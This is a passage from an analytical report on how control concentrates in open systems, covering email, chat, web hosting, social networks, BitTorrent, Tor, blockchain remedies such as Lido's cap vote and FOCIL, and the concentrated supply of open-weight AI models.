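A third measurement supports the current level. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *They Will See Johnny's Message*, tested mail servers for a new type of encryption. Their results imply that Google receives mail for about 146,000 popular domains and Microsoft for 103,000 to 114,000. Berezin's percentages work out to about 144,000 and 111,000, respectively. Google's share is higher in Park and colleagues' data, at about 29 percent, mainly because they left out domains whose servers didn't reliably offer encryption.

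Email isn't very concentrated by the measures used for blockchains. Google and Microsoft's shares add about 760 points to the HHI on the scale regulators use, almost the same as for Ethereum's stakers, and at least eight providers would have to combine to reach half of Berezin's domains. But email isn't decided by majority vote, and a large provider has power because it can refuse mail. If Google and Microsoft both rejected Mira's messages and she wrote to ten organizations chosen at random from Berezin's list, the chance that none of them used either company would be below 1 percent.

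Domain counts are also a poor measure of how individual users are distributed, because Gmail.com is a single domain with well over a billion users. *The Death of Decentralized Email* states that five companies have more than 90 percent of email users, but gives no source. The true figure for personal accounts is surely much higher than the shares in the table.

Many organizations outside the United States use the large American email providers. In 2021, 65 percent of popular domains ending in .br, Brazil's country code, used Google or Microsoft. Domestic companies led in China and Russia. Liu and colleagues note that American law can compel Google and Microsoft to hand over mail wherever they store it.

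Concentration can also spread a security improvement quickly. Park and colleagues checked which domains could receive mail using encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. This matters now because an eavesdropper can record mail today and decrypt it later. Google accounted for 87 percent of the domains that could, so its decision to support the encryption made it available to about 146,000 domains. Fewer than 850 domains with their own servers could receive mail this way. Microsoft's servers didn't support it, which left more than 100,000 domains without the protection. Google accepted the new encryption for incoming mail but used the old kind when it sent messages to the researchers' server.

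### What an open standard still secures

A business that owns its domain can change mail providers and keep its addresses. It copies its mailboxes to the new provider and changes its MX record, and correspondents notice nothing. Many domains move. More than a quarter of the self-hosted domains that switched between 2017 and 2021 went to Google or Microsoft, but others chose smaller companies. Among American government domains, Google lost customers after 2019, mostly to Microsoft.

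Someone with a gmail.com address is less free to switch providers, because Google owns the domain. They can open an account elsewhere and forward their mail as long as Google allows it, but they have to give everyone a new address. The standard therefore protects domain owners much better than it protects most individuals.

A business that moves its email away from Google can escape the company's prices and Google's access to its stored mail. But its messages still have to pass Google's spam filters to reach people who use Google for email.

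### How Usenet emptied and Google left open chat

Usenet, which began at two American universities around 1980, carried public discussions on thousands of subjects. A user posted to a local server, and the servers copied the message to one another until all of them had it. No company owned Usenet or took it over, but people left it.

Part of the reason was cost. Each server kept its own copy of the groups it carried, so an operator's storage bill grew with everyone else's posts, especially after people began to post films and software. Spam became common from 1994, and nobody could ban a spammer from the whole network. Web forums had moderators and were easier to use. AOL dropped Usenet in 2005, several large American internet providers followed in 2008, and Duke University, one of Usenet's birthplaces, closed its server in 2010. Google had bought the best-known archive in 2001, and its Google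 Groups service was many people's only access to Usenet. Google Groups stopped carrying new posts in February 2024, though some Usenet servers still run.

Chat came closer to capture. The Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol (XMPP) works much like email, with addresses of the same form and servers that exchange messages. Google built its chat service, Google Talk, on XMPP in 2005 and connected it to other servers in early 2006. People on small XMPP servers could then reach friends who used Gmail. In May 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, that did not connect to other companies' servers. That week Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, complained that Microsoft had let its users reach Google's without opening its network in return. As Google moved people to Hangouts, users of small servers lost those contacts, although their own software still worked.

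Google abandoned open chat but kept open email, probably because closing email would cut users off from a larger share of their contacts. Few Google Talk users had many contacts on independent XMPP servers. But a business that uses Google for mail still has to reach customers and suppliers who use other providers, and Google handles mail for only about a fifth of the domains Berezin studied. Email stays open partly because no provider has grown large enough to do without the others. Nottingham concludes more generally that federation is voluntary, and observes that many of the largest XMPP services don't connect to those run by anyone else.

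### Websites behind a few companies

Anyone can still publish a website from their own computer, but few popular sites work that way. *A First Look at the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (Wang, MacMillan and colleagues, 2021) found that five companies (Cloudflare, Amazon, Akamai, Fastly and Google) hosted the front pages of 62 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites. More than three quarters of those sites relied on a single organization to answer DNS queries for them. If that organization's DNS service failed, browsers couldn't find the site even if the site's own servers were running.

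The wider web was less concentrated. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) examined 150 million domains and found that five American companies hosted just over a third of them. It also found that one policy change by Cloudflare moved about 17 million domains to Google's cloud. Google became the largest host in the data, though probably few of those domains' owners chose to switch.

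About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, many of them for protection. An attacker can knock a small site offline by flooding it with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. Cloudflare places its own much larger network in front of the site, absorbs the flood and passes on the genuine visitors. Its basic service is free. The web fits Buterin's account of how protectors gain power where attack is easy. Email fits it too, with spam as the form of attack.

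On 18 November 2025, an error at Cloudflare took much of the web offline. Engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which made it return duplicate entries for a file that helps detect automated visitors. The file doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, causing the software to crash. Cloudflare sends out a new version of the file every few minutes, so the fault spread across its network. From about 11:20 UTC, visitors to X, ChatGPT and many smaller sites saw error messages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the company reported everything normal at 17:06.

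The sites' own servers were mostly fine, but many owners couldn't log in to Cloudflare to point their domains straight at those servers, because the login page used Cloudflare's own test for automated visitors and the test was down. Owners who did log in and make the change would have left their sites open to attack.

Cloudflare has data centers in hundreds of cities, so no power cut could have caused this. Two years earlier, Nottingham had written that large providers guard against the failure of any one component but generally run one codebase under one system of control, and a mistake in either can reach every machine.

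### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon, which launched in 2016, has thousands of servers, most of them tiny. The non-profit that develops the software runs the largest server by far, mastodon.social, which had between a quarter and a third of all registered accounts in 2025.

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 drove many people to Mastodon. Its monthly users rose from about 300,000 to 2.5 million in two months, then fell back to about a million or fewer. *Flocking to Mastodon* (He, Zia and colleagues, 2023) tracked about 136,000 of the arrivals and found about 96 percent of them on the largest quarter of servers. That quarter still included a great many separate operators, but newcomers did prefer large servers, and the project later strengthened that preference. Because newcomers had found choosing a server confusing, Mastodon's official app began suggesting mastodon.social by default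 in 2023.

A Mastodon user who changes servers can take their followers along if the old server cooperates, but not their old posts. Only about 4 percent of the users studied in *Flocking to Mastodon* had switched. Most of the users studied had been on Mastodon for a few weeks or months, and some may have been content where they were. The low rate doesn't prove that users are trapped, or show whether they would leave an operator who treated them badly.

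A larger network may also connect to Mastodon and later cut it off, as Google Talk did to XMPP. Threads, a social network owned by Meta, began to exchange posts with Mastodon servers in 2024. Threads has hundreds of millions of users, so they would lose little if Meta closed the connection. Some Mastodon servers block Threads for this reason.

Bluesky gives users a stronger right to move than Mastodon does. Users can move their accounts to another server with their posts and followers, and those who have prepared a backup and a recovery key can do so even if the old server refuses to help. Yet by late 2025 the company's own servers held nearly all of Bluesky's roughly 40 million accounts. When millions of people joined after the November 2024 US election, almost all signed up with the company because its app directed them there. Most users also depend on the company for the service that assembles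 their feeds and the directory that records where each account is.

The design did make a difference in August 2025. Mississippi had passed a law requiring social networks to check users' ages, and Bluesky blocked the state instead of complying. The block covered only Bluesky's own app, so people in Mississippi could still read and post with the same accounts through other developers' apps. Few probably knew this, but users blocked by a closed network have no such option.

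### BitTorrent and Tor

Some open systems have stayed decentralized for more than twenty years. BitTorrent, released in 2001, divides a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file also uploads pieces to others. The software gives priority to users who upload in return. Napster, its best-known predecessor, kept a central index of songs, and American courts forced it to close in 2001. BitTorrent at first needed servers called trackers to help downloaders find one another, but from 2005 users' programs could also do this by sharing the information among themselves. Downloads continued after The Pirate Bay, the most famous site for BitTorrent files, switched off its tracker in 2009.

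BitTorrent avoids the problem of unsolicited messages, which ruined small mail servers, because its users choose every file they download. They don't need a permanent account or a good reputation to take part, and anyone who downloads also helps run the network.

BitTorrent becomes concentrated where users have to judge whether a file is genuine. Cuevas and colleagues, in *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven?* (2010), found that about a hundred publishers supplied two thirds of the files they examined and accounted for three quarters of the downloads. People also find files through a few search sites, which courts can block. BitTorrent itself has stayed decentralized, but many former users now get films and music from centralized companies such as Netflix and Spotify.

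Tor hides who is visiting which website by passing traffic through three volunteer-run computers, called relays. Each relay has only the addresses of its neighbors in the chain. An observer who runs both the first (entry) and last (exit) relay can match the traffic and identify the user. A party with a share g of entry capacity and e of exit capacity holds both ends of a randomly chosen connection with probability g × e. The unknown party that once ran 40 percent of Tor's exits would also have needed entry relays to identify users this way. With 5 percent of entry capacity, it would have held both ends of 2 percent of connections.

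Tor has several thousand relays, and no company dominates them, although large operators carry more than an equal share of the traffic because Tor favors relays with high bandwidth. Tor also has a small central part by design, made up of nine directory servers run by people the project trusts. These servers vote every hour on the list of valid relays, and users' software accepts a list that at least five of them have signed. Without them, an attacker could invent thousands of relays and send users to them. The non-profit that develops the software has long depended on US government grants.

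Bodó and colleagues see such centers in distributed networks generally, because the people who maintain the rules a network runs on often work in centralized or hierarchical groups. They found no distributed network whose governance was both distributed and effective.

### What technical standards can do

Nottingham's RFC 9518 appeared in the same series as the standards for email and the web, but it gives his own view, not the consensus of the engineers who write those standards. He calls a function centralized when one party or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" its use.

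He argues that standards bodies have little power to stop this, because nobody has to adopt a standard and the main causes of concentration are commercial. Refusing to publish a protocol because it permits concentration would achieve nothing, since the internet's basic protocols all carry centralized services. Attempts to decentralize one part of a system also tend to move control to another part. The web looked like a decentralizing force until large sites learned to exploit network effects. He also thinks some centralization is useful or unavoidable. The DNS, for instance, needs a single authoritative list of names. He would rather put such a list under a body that represents many interests, though the interests that body governs may capture it.

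Nottingham's advice is therefore modest. Standards should make it easy to switch providers, which requires a specification complete enough that one product can replace another and simple enough that several teams can build it. Web browsers are too complex to meet the second condition. Engineers can also standardize features that now lock users in, such as the format of a contact list, and laws requiring interoperability could then give companies a reason to adopt those standards. When a third party handles communication, Nottingham thinks at least one side should have chosen that party, which should see only what its task requires.

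The web's move to encryption is his best example of success. Early web traffic was readable, so a network operator could insert a machine that read and changed pages without either side knowing. The encrypted protocol HTTPS took that power away from every network operator. Many site owners later gave that power to Cloudflare, which usually decrypts their visitors' traffic to filter it. The owners chose to do this, as he recommends, but Cloudflare can see everything that passes through.

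Two companies receive mail for nearly two fifths of popular domains, even though email follows most of Nottingham's advice, with a complete specification, many competing programs and an easy way to change providers. Chat also had a good standard, but most people use services that don't follow it. The difference between email and chat suggests that a standard is most useful when many large parties already depend on it.

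### How the choice of examples affects the answer

Critics of decentralization usually cite email, while its defenders cite BitTorrent and Tor. *Failure modes for decentralized systems* argues the strongest form of the critics' position, that any decentralized system will eventually come under central control. It illustrates this with the DNS, email, the American telephone network, web browsers and blockchains, but not with BitTorrent or Tor.

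The essay also defines failure very broadly. A system fails if a few operators dominate it, one group controls its rules, or any vital part is centralized. Almost every system fails by this definition. Because the essay sets no deadline, a system that hasn't failed yet isn't evidence against the essay's claim. A narrower question is whether five operators together could stop most use of a system.

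| System | A central part | Could five operators stop most use? |
|---|---|---|
| Email, by domain | DNS | No, the five largest receive mail for at most 45 percent |
| The 10,000 most popular websites, 2021 | DNS | Yes, five companies hosted 62 percent of front pages |
| Bluesky | Account directory | Yes, one company could |
| BitTorrent | Search sites | No |
| Tor | Nine directory servers | Yes, if five directory servers stopped signing |

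Every system has a central part, so the broad definition doesn't distinguish between them. The narrow one does, but it puts email on the defenders' side and Tor on the critics', which neither camp would accept. Counting operators doesn't capture their incentives or whom they can harm. Tor's directory operators have no commercial reason to abuse their position, and their votes are public. Email's large providers already exclude some honest senders without coordinating with anyone.

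The sample is also biased toward famous cases, because people write about open systems that grew large and then disappointed someone. Hundreds of small protocols never attracted enough users for anyone to want control of them, so they provide no evidence about whether a protocol stays decentralized as it grows. A fairer test would define failure in advance and then examine every open communication protocol that reached, say, a million users by 2005, including those that people abandoned.

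Judging open protocols by these histories would also require a comparison group. Closed services from the same years have a poor record too. Microsoft shut down its Messenger in most countries in 2013, AOL shut down Instant Messenger in 2017, and users could not keep using either service without the company. When Google ended its last support for Google Talk in 2022, independent XMPP servers, including some that had lost their Gmail contacts, were still exchanging messages.

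## Results of attempts to prevent or reverse concentration

People who run open systems often notice when control concentrates, and some have tried to stop it. Their remedies include promises by dominant operators, new protocol rules, subsidies, voting reforms and laws. Few of these remedies have been measured well, and when a large operator's share falls after one, the cause may be something else.

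### Lido's vote on limiting itself

A dominant operator could choose to stop growing. On 10 May 2022, Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote that "Lido passing 1/3 is a centralization attack on PoS" (proof of stake). Fortune's *Lido largest ether staking service has centralization problem raising red flags* (2022) reports that he suggested Lido and similar services limit their shares and investors reduce their exposure to Lido. Ryan expected network effects to leave room for only a few staking tokens. In remarks quoted in The Defiant's *Lido rejects self limiting*, he warned that Lido's token holders could then make validators censor payments by threatening to remove those who refused.

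Holders of LDO, the token that governs Lido, voted from 24 June to 1 July 2022 on whether to consider limiting Lido's share of staked ether, which was then more than 31 percent. A yes would only have led to a second vote on how to set the limit, according to The Block's *Lido DAO begins voting on whether to limit its Ethereum staking dominance*. CoinGape's *Lido Community Votes Against Proposal to Limit Ethereum Staking* reports that 99.81 percent were against in a count taken during the voting.

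Opponents of limiting Lido's share had a serious argument. Vasiliy Shapovalov, a Lido developer, told Fortune that one purpose of Lido was to keep exchanges from dominating staking. A participant in the forum thread *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?* wrote that another pool could take Lido's place and might not limit itself. But LDO holders also had a financial interest in Lido's growth, and people who staked ether through Lido could vote only if they also held LDO. In 2023 several smaller services, including Rocket Pool and StakeWise, did promise to stay below 22 percent of all staked ether, but they were so far below that level that the promise did not constrain them.

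Lido's share later fell anyway, from nearly a third to under a quarter. Competition explains this better than restraint does, since Lido kept accepting deposits and did not raise its fee. The rival ether.fi attracted stakers with extra rewards and became the third-largest staker. Ethereum also began to allow withdrawals of staked ether in April 2023. Before that, Lido had an advantage over ordinary staking because selling a staking token was the only quick way out. Ryan's campaign may have persuaded some stakers to go elsewhere, but they can't be distinguished in the figures from people who left for higher returns.

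Public pressure worked much faster on Marathon Digital Holdings, an American mining company. Spark's *Stratum V2* recounts that Marathon began excluding transactions linked to the US sanctions list from its Bitcoin blocks in May 2021 and stopped within a month after heavy criticism. Its first filtered block had also earned less in fees than a normal one, so critics were asking Marathon to make a more profitable choice, whereas Ryan was asking Lido to give up business.

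### Ethereum's planned rules for block building

Ethereum's developers plan two rule changes that would not depend on operators restraining themselves. The first, enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS), would move the sale of blocks from relays into the protocol. Relays now hide the contents of a builder's block until it is sold and protect the validator if the builder fails to deliver, and the protocol would have to do both. Under ePBS, a builder puts down a deposit and signs a bid containing a fingerprint of its block's contents. The validator commits to a bid, the builder reveals the contents, and a committee of validators votes on whether they arrived on time. A builder that withholds the contents still owes the payment.

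Relays might survive this change because builders and validators may still use them for features that the protocol lacks, according to *Glamsterdam*, a page on Ethereum's website about the upgrade that includes ePBS. The upgrade's main purpose is to increase capacity, and ePBS helps by extending the time for sending a block's data across the network from 2 seconds to about 9. But if prices move against a builder during the extra time, it may prefer to lose its bid and leave the block empty.

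ePBS also leaves builders free to choose transactions, and two builders were assembling most blocks in 2024. Fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL) would limit that freedom. For each block, 16 randomly chosen validators would each publish a list of waiting transactions. The builder would have to include every valid one that fits, and other validators would refuse to vote for a block that left any out.

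If a share f of validators left a payment off their lists, the chance that all 16 lists omitted it would be f¹⁶. The table compares a payment's average wait today, when a given share of blocks exclude it, with its average wait under FOCIL, when the same share of validators leave it off their lists. The FOCIL column assumes that every builder wants to exclude the payment.

| Share that excludes the payment (percent) | Average wait today (seconds) | Average wait with FOCIL (seconds) |
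|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 12 |
| 79 | 57 | 12 |
| 90 | 120 | 15 |
| 99 | 1,200 | 81 |

FOCIL would therefore greatly help a payment that almost everybody refuses, but would barely help one that half of all blocks already include. It works only if validators enforce it, and those with more than half of the stake could ignore the lists and let builders ignore them too. In February 2026, six businesses together held that much. Still, six stakers would find it harder to coordinate to block a payment than two builders would. FOCIL also doesn't help a payment sent privately to one builder, because committee members never see it.

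Lido's contributors, who would have had to give up growth under a cap, backed FOCIL in the forum thread *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*. By then, 8 of the 11 teams that write Ethereum's software had built prototypes of it.

Neither change was in use in early December 2026. Developers have scheduled ePBS for the public test network Hoodi on 15 December, seven weeks later than an earlier plan, but have set no date for Ethereum itself, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026) announced FOCIL for the next upgrade. The foundation's developers aimed to start a first small test network for FOCIL on 31 August, according to its *focil-devnet-0 spec*. The *Hegotá* page on Ethereum's website lists the second quarter of 2027 as the expected but unconfirmed date for the upgrade. Filtering by relays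 peaked in November 2022, so even on schedule FOCIL would arrive about four and a half years after the peak.

### Letting Bitcoin miners fill their own blocks

Since 2012, Bitcoin pools have sent work to their miners through a protocol called Stratum, which lets the pool choose the transactions. A newer version, Stratum V2, lets miners that run a Bitcoin node choose them instead. The miner proposes a block, the pool checks that the reward goes to the right address, and the miner starts work. DATUM, a system from the pool OCEAN, offers the same choice on equipment that uses the old protocol.

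In May 2026 seven companies, including the operators of Foundry, AntPool and F2Pool, joined the group that develops the Stratum V2 protocol. ForkLog reported that together they control at least 75 percent of Bitcoin's computing power. But joining the group doesn't oblige a pool to use the protocol, or to let miners choose transactions if it does. Spark's *Block Template Construction* lists only two pools that let miners choose: OCEAN, with about 2 percent of computing power, and DMND, with less than 1 percent.

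Most miners who use Stratum V2 still let the pool choose the transactions, according to Spark, which sells Bitcoin payment software and supports the change. These miners mainly want the protocol's speed and encryption. Braiins' *SECURITY ALERT* describes a November 2026 attack that rerouted internet traffic and sent miners on unencrypted connections to an impostor pool. Braiins runs a pool and sells mining software, so it has an interest in the upgrade, but encryption does protect against that attack. The developers hoped that Stratum V2 would carry 40 to 60 percent of computing power by the end of 2026, but it could reach that share without changing who chooses Bitcoin's transactions.

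A small miner has little reason to choose the transactions in its own blocks. With one hundred-thousandth of the network's power, it would have to run a node all year to fill about one block every two years. The cost of running a node hardly matters to a large miner. GoMining, one of the ten largest, worked with DMND to produce the first block filled by a miner under Stratum V2. GoMining used it to include transactions from its own payment product, Bitcoin Magazine reported. Wider adoption would probably shift the choice of transactions to large mining companies first, which would still be an improvement on three pools making it.

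Contrary to Spark's claim, a pool could still reject a miner's block because of the transactions in it, since the pool pays the miners and can refuse to pay for work on blocks it dislikes. The miner would at least know about the refusal and could leave, whereas miners on the old protocol may never learn that their pool is filtering transactions. The change also would not spread out computing power, as crypto.news' *Foundry and AntPool back Stratum V2 protocol* points out, since the same pools could keep the same shares of it.

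Outsiders can check who chooses a block's transactions by comparing the work that mining pools send to their miners. b10c's *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* did this for large pools and found groups that share the same unfinished blocks. Blocks filled by independent miners should look different from the pool's own, so repeating the measurement could show whether tools that let miners choose transactions are having an effect. This would be better evidence than a list of companies that have joined a working group.

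### A staking token without a company

The designers of Tezos's planned staking token, sTEZ, accept that one token may win most of the market, and they want that token to have no owner. Users would deposit tez, the network's currency, directly with the protocol and receive sTEZ in return. Each token would be worth an equal share of the tez the system holds, so if it holds 1.05 million tez and has issued 1 million tokens, someone who deposits 1,050 tez receives 1,000 tokens. Rewards would raise the token's value, and penalties for misbehaving validators would lower it for every holder.

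In the design by Bourgoin and colleagues, the protocol also decides which validators get the deposits. Any validator that meets published conditions can register, stating the fee it charges and the maximum deposits it will take. The software ranks validators by fee, assigns deposits up to each one's limit, and removes any that incur a penalty. No company could exclude a validator for refusing to censor a payment, as Ryan feared could happen with Lido.

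But a large operator could get around the limits by registering several validators, as it could with Sui's cap. Ranking by fee also favors large operators, because they usually have lower costs than small ones. The power to change the limits would pass from a company's managers to Tezos's validators, who vote on all changes to its rules and would be voting on their own income. Tezos has had 20 upgrades since 2018 without a split, so the voting procedure itself works. The token was still a design when Bourgoin and colleagues described it in May 2026, and there are no results yet to compare with Lido's.

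### Directing money to small operators

Subsidies can quickly increase the number of operators, as the Solana Foundation's did, but few small validators could survive once its support ended. The network might have had even fewer validators without the program. A better test would compare applicants who just met the foundation's requirements with similar applicants who just missed them, and follow both groups for several years after the payments end.

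Lido supports small operators through its Community Staking Module, which lets anyone run validators with Lido users' ether after posting a much smaller deposit than a validator normally needs. LDO holders set the maximum share of Lido's stake that the module may receive. They approved an increase by 63.88 million votes to 1.1, according to Goverland, a site that tracks DAO votes. Those votes represented about 6 percent of all LDO, so holders of a small part of the supply decided how much stake independent operators could receive. The module makes Lido's operators more varied, but they depend on Lido for their stake, much as Solana's small validators depend on the foundation.

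### Quadratic voting and funding

In quadratic voting, n votes on the same question cost n² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on one question or 1 vote on each of 100 questions. A person who cares a great deal about a question can still have more influence on it, but each additional vote costs more than the last. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used the method to rank bills. Each member had the same number of credits and couldn't get more by posing as several people.

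Anybody can open many addresses on a blockchain, and under quadratic voting, owners who split their credits among several addresses get more votes. Owners can defeat the reward rules that Kwon and colleagues studied in the same way, by splitting their coins. If a DAO adopted quadratic voting without checking identities, its voting power could become more concentrated than before, because professional investors are better at managing many addresses.

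Quadratic funding applies the idea to donations, and is one of the ways Buterin has promoted to pay for goods that benefit everyone. He proposed it in 2018 with Zoë Hitzig and the economist Glen Weyl. If donors give a project amounts c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, a sponsor adds

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)² − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

A hundred gifts of $1 attract $9,900 in matching funds because they show that many people value the project, while a single gift of $100 attracts nothing. In practice the sponsor has a fixed budget and reduces all the payments to fit. Suppose the budget is $10,000 and one project has a hundred real donors who give $1 each. If a fraudster uses a hundred accounts to give $1 each to a fake project, the fake project takes half the money.

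Gitcoin, which has run the best-known quadratic funding rounds since 2019, introduced a system that scores how likely an account is to belong to a distinct person, based on evidence such as the user's other accounts and past activity. The sponsor then relies on whoever issues and scores that evidence, and honest donors with little online history may count for less.

Identity checks don't stop real people from colluding. If ten project owners each give $10 to all ten of their projects, each owner spends $100 and gets $100 back, and the formula adds $900 to each project. The sponsor can reduce the payment for pairs of donors who often support the same projects, but this also penalizes honest people with similar interests. Secret voting makes bribery harder because voters can't prove to a buyer how they voted. Existing tools for secret voting on Ethereum need a coordinator who can see the votes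 but can't change the result without being detected.

Quadratic funding has given small donors more say in how sponsors' money is spent than matching each dollar equally would have, but it has not dispersed control of the organizations that use it. Gitcoin, for example, governs itself by token votes, and delegation concentrated votes there more than at most other DAOs.

### Accountability and the European messaging law

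Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, argues in *What to do once you admit that decentralizing everything never seems to work* that decentralizing technology alone "does not guarantee decentralized outcomes". He observes that people respond to platform monopolies by designing more of this technology, then are surprised by the centralization that appears in another part of the system, or ignore it. Schneider wants designers to specify what they intend to decentralize, expect power to concentrate elsewhere, and create institutions that hold the people with that power accountable.

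Many builders of decentralized systems would object that making a center accountable still leaves power centralized, and that they turned to technology because courts and regulators had failed them or were themselves the threat. This objection is fair when a government is doing the censoring. It is weaker when a company or a few token holders are in control, because their users currently have no institution to appeal to.

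Lido has since adopted something close to what Schneider recommends. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* describes a system that lets holders of Lido's staking token delay or block decisions by LDO holders. Stakers object by depositing their tokens in a special account. Deposits equal to 1 percent of the ether staked through Lido start a delay, and at 10 percent the decision must wait until objectors have been able to withdraw their money. This gave stakers a defense against LDO holders, though it did not make Lido smaller. The defense depends on stakers noticing a harmful proposal in time, and most small holders pay little attention to votes.

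The European Union has tried to hold the largest messaging services accountable by law. Its Digital Markets Act requires them to exchange messages with any competitor that asks. Since March 2024 the requirement has applied to two services, Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. It first covered text messages and files sent between two people. Group chats followed in 2025, and calls are due in 2027. If such a law had covered Google in 2013, Google might have had to keep its chat service connected to small XMPP servers.

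Few competitors have asked to connect to WhatsApp. It announced its first two connections, with the little-known start-ups BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025, twenty months after its duty to let competitors connect began. Signal and Threema, which have many more users, declined because they did not want to weaken their privacy protections. A competitor has to accept Meta's technical terms and provide equally strong encryption, and WhatsApp users in Europe have to turn the feature on. The number of partners is a crude measure of uptake, but connecting to these two can't have changed the market much.

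The conditions may be too demanding, but Europeans may also have little need for the connection. Most already have WhatsApp, and installing a second free app is easier than persuading two companies to link their services. People who refuse to use WhatsApp would benefit most, and they tend to use Signal or Threema. The law may still be useful as a guarantee for a future competitor. So far it has opened WhatsApp's network, but few people have left as a result. Similarly, Bluesky users have the right to move their accounts, but nearly all remain on the company's servers.

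### Who pays to keep control dispersed

| Remedy | Status in early December 2026 | Measured effect on control | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on Lido | Rejected in 2022 | None | Lido's token holders would have |
| ePBS and FOCIL | In testing | None yet | Software teams and all validators |
| Blocks filled by miners | Under 3 percent of Bitcoin's power | Small | Miners who run a node |
| Tezos's staking token | Design published in May 2026 | None yet | Validators and stakers |
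| Support for small validators | In use on Solana | More validators while support lasts | The foundation |
| Quadratic funding | In use since 2019 | Small donors direct more money | Sponsors and identity checkers |
| European messaging duty | In force since 2024 | Very small | Meta, its competitors and regulators |

None of these remedies has clearly reduced a dominant operator's share. The better-documented successes, such as the decline of Prysm and of relay filtering, involved participants who could switch easily and often had their own reason to, such as a faster relay.

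A miner who runs a node, by contrast, pays the whole cost but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, because the node makes everyone's payments harder to censor. A token holder who studies every proposal likewise does all the work for a tiny part of the benefit. Such people may contribute out of conviction, but they have to keep contributing for as long as the system exists, and a foundation that pays them can run out of money or change its priorities.

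Protocol rules such as FOCIL avoid this problem by requiring every validator to do the work, so none can save money by leaving it to others without breaking the rules. But a small group of developers must first write the rules and persuade nearly everyone to install them, including the large validator operators whose power the rules would limit.

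## Who supplies open AI models and AI-based defense today

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's permission. In the summer of 2026, export controls briefly cut off overseas access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading closed models, but no such order could take back a model that people had already downloaded. This independence is a large part of Buterin's case for open weights, but it applies only to using models, not to making them. A few companies make the models that most people download, and one website distributes most of them. The AI-discovered flaws that caused the most alarm in 2026 were found with models that two companies had not released.

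### How far open models trail closed ones

Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek, release many of the strongest open-weight models. On a general index of ability from 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

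| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla | General ability, average gap | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Barry, undated | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. The longest lag in its table is in cybersecurity, the skill that matters most for digital defense. That figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI.

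Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends held, but Mozilla observes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so a forecast from two fitted curves deserves little trust. All of these estimates compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Companies test stronger models internally for months, so open models are further behind the best model in existence, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

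### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, which had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million, or 46 percent, and Meta's Llama for 476 million, or 23 percent. The Nakamoto coefficient is therefore 2 for a majority of downloads and 1 for a third. The two families alone contribute about 2,700 points to the HHI, which is enough to count as highly concentrated and more than three times the HHI for Ethereum's stakers.

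Developers often adapt an existing model by training it a little further, and 69 percent of new adaptations in February 2026 started from Qwen. Meta's share of new adaptations peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026. At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had up to 60 percent of downloads, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. The leaders have changed every year or two while downloads stayed concentrated, much as Bitcoin mining stayed concentrated while its leading pools changed.

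Estimates of Qwen's lead vary. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives, as Rai reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Hugging Face, the website where most developers get their models, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its August report, according to Constellation Research. The same report put Qwen's downloads at about 2 billion, according to theCUBE Research. Alibaba's figure may include downloads from other sites. Even 2 billion is several times the 2026 downloads for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million).

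Download counts are also a poor measure of use, because an automated test can download the same small model every hour while a bank can download a model once and run it for a year. Lambert and Brand therefore checked OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and counts the tokens (fragments of words) they process. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31 percent of the open-model traffic there and Xiaomi had 27 percent. Meta's share had fallen from 37 percent to zero in a year, though zero here means only that none of its models was still in the monthly top ten. Traffic can move that fast because users who pay per request can switch models by changing one line of code.

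Some other figures make the supply look much more or much less concentrated than it is. About 200 models, or 0.01 percent of those on Hugging Face, get nearly half of the downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. But most of the rest are experiments that nobody else was meant to use, so this figure overstates concentration, much as a very high Gini coefficient does for a token with millions of tiny holders. Hugging Face (2026) reports that industry's share of development fell from about 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17 to 39 percent. These figures understate concentration because many independents repackage large companies' models, a practice that *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) also found to be growing. For example, Unsloth, the third-largest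 source of derivatives, publishes compressed and ready-to-adapt versions of existing models, many of them versions of Qwen.

### Running a model and making one

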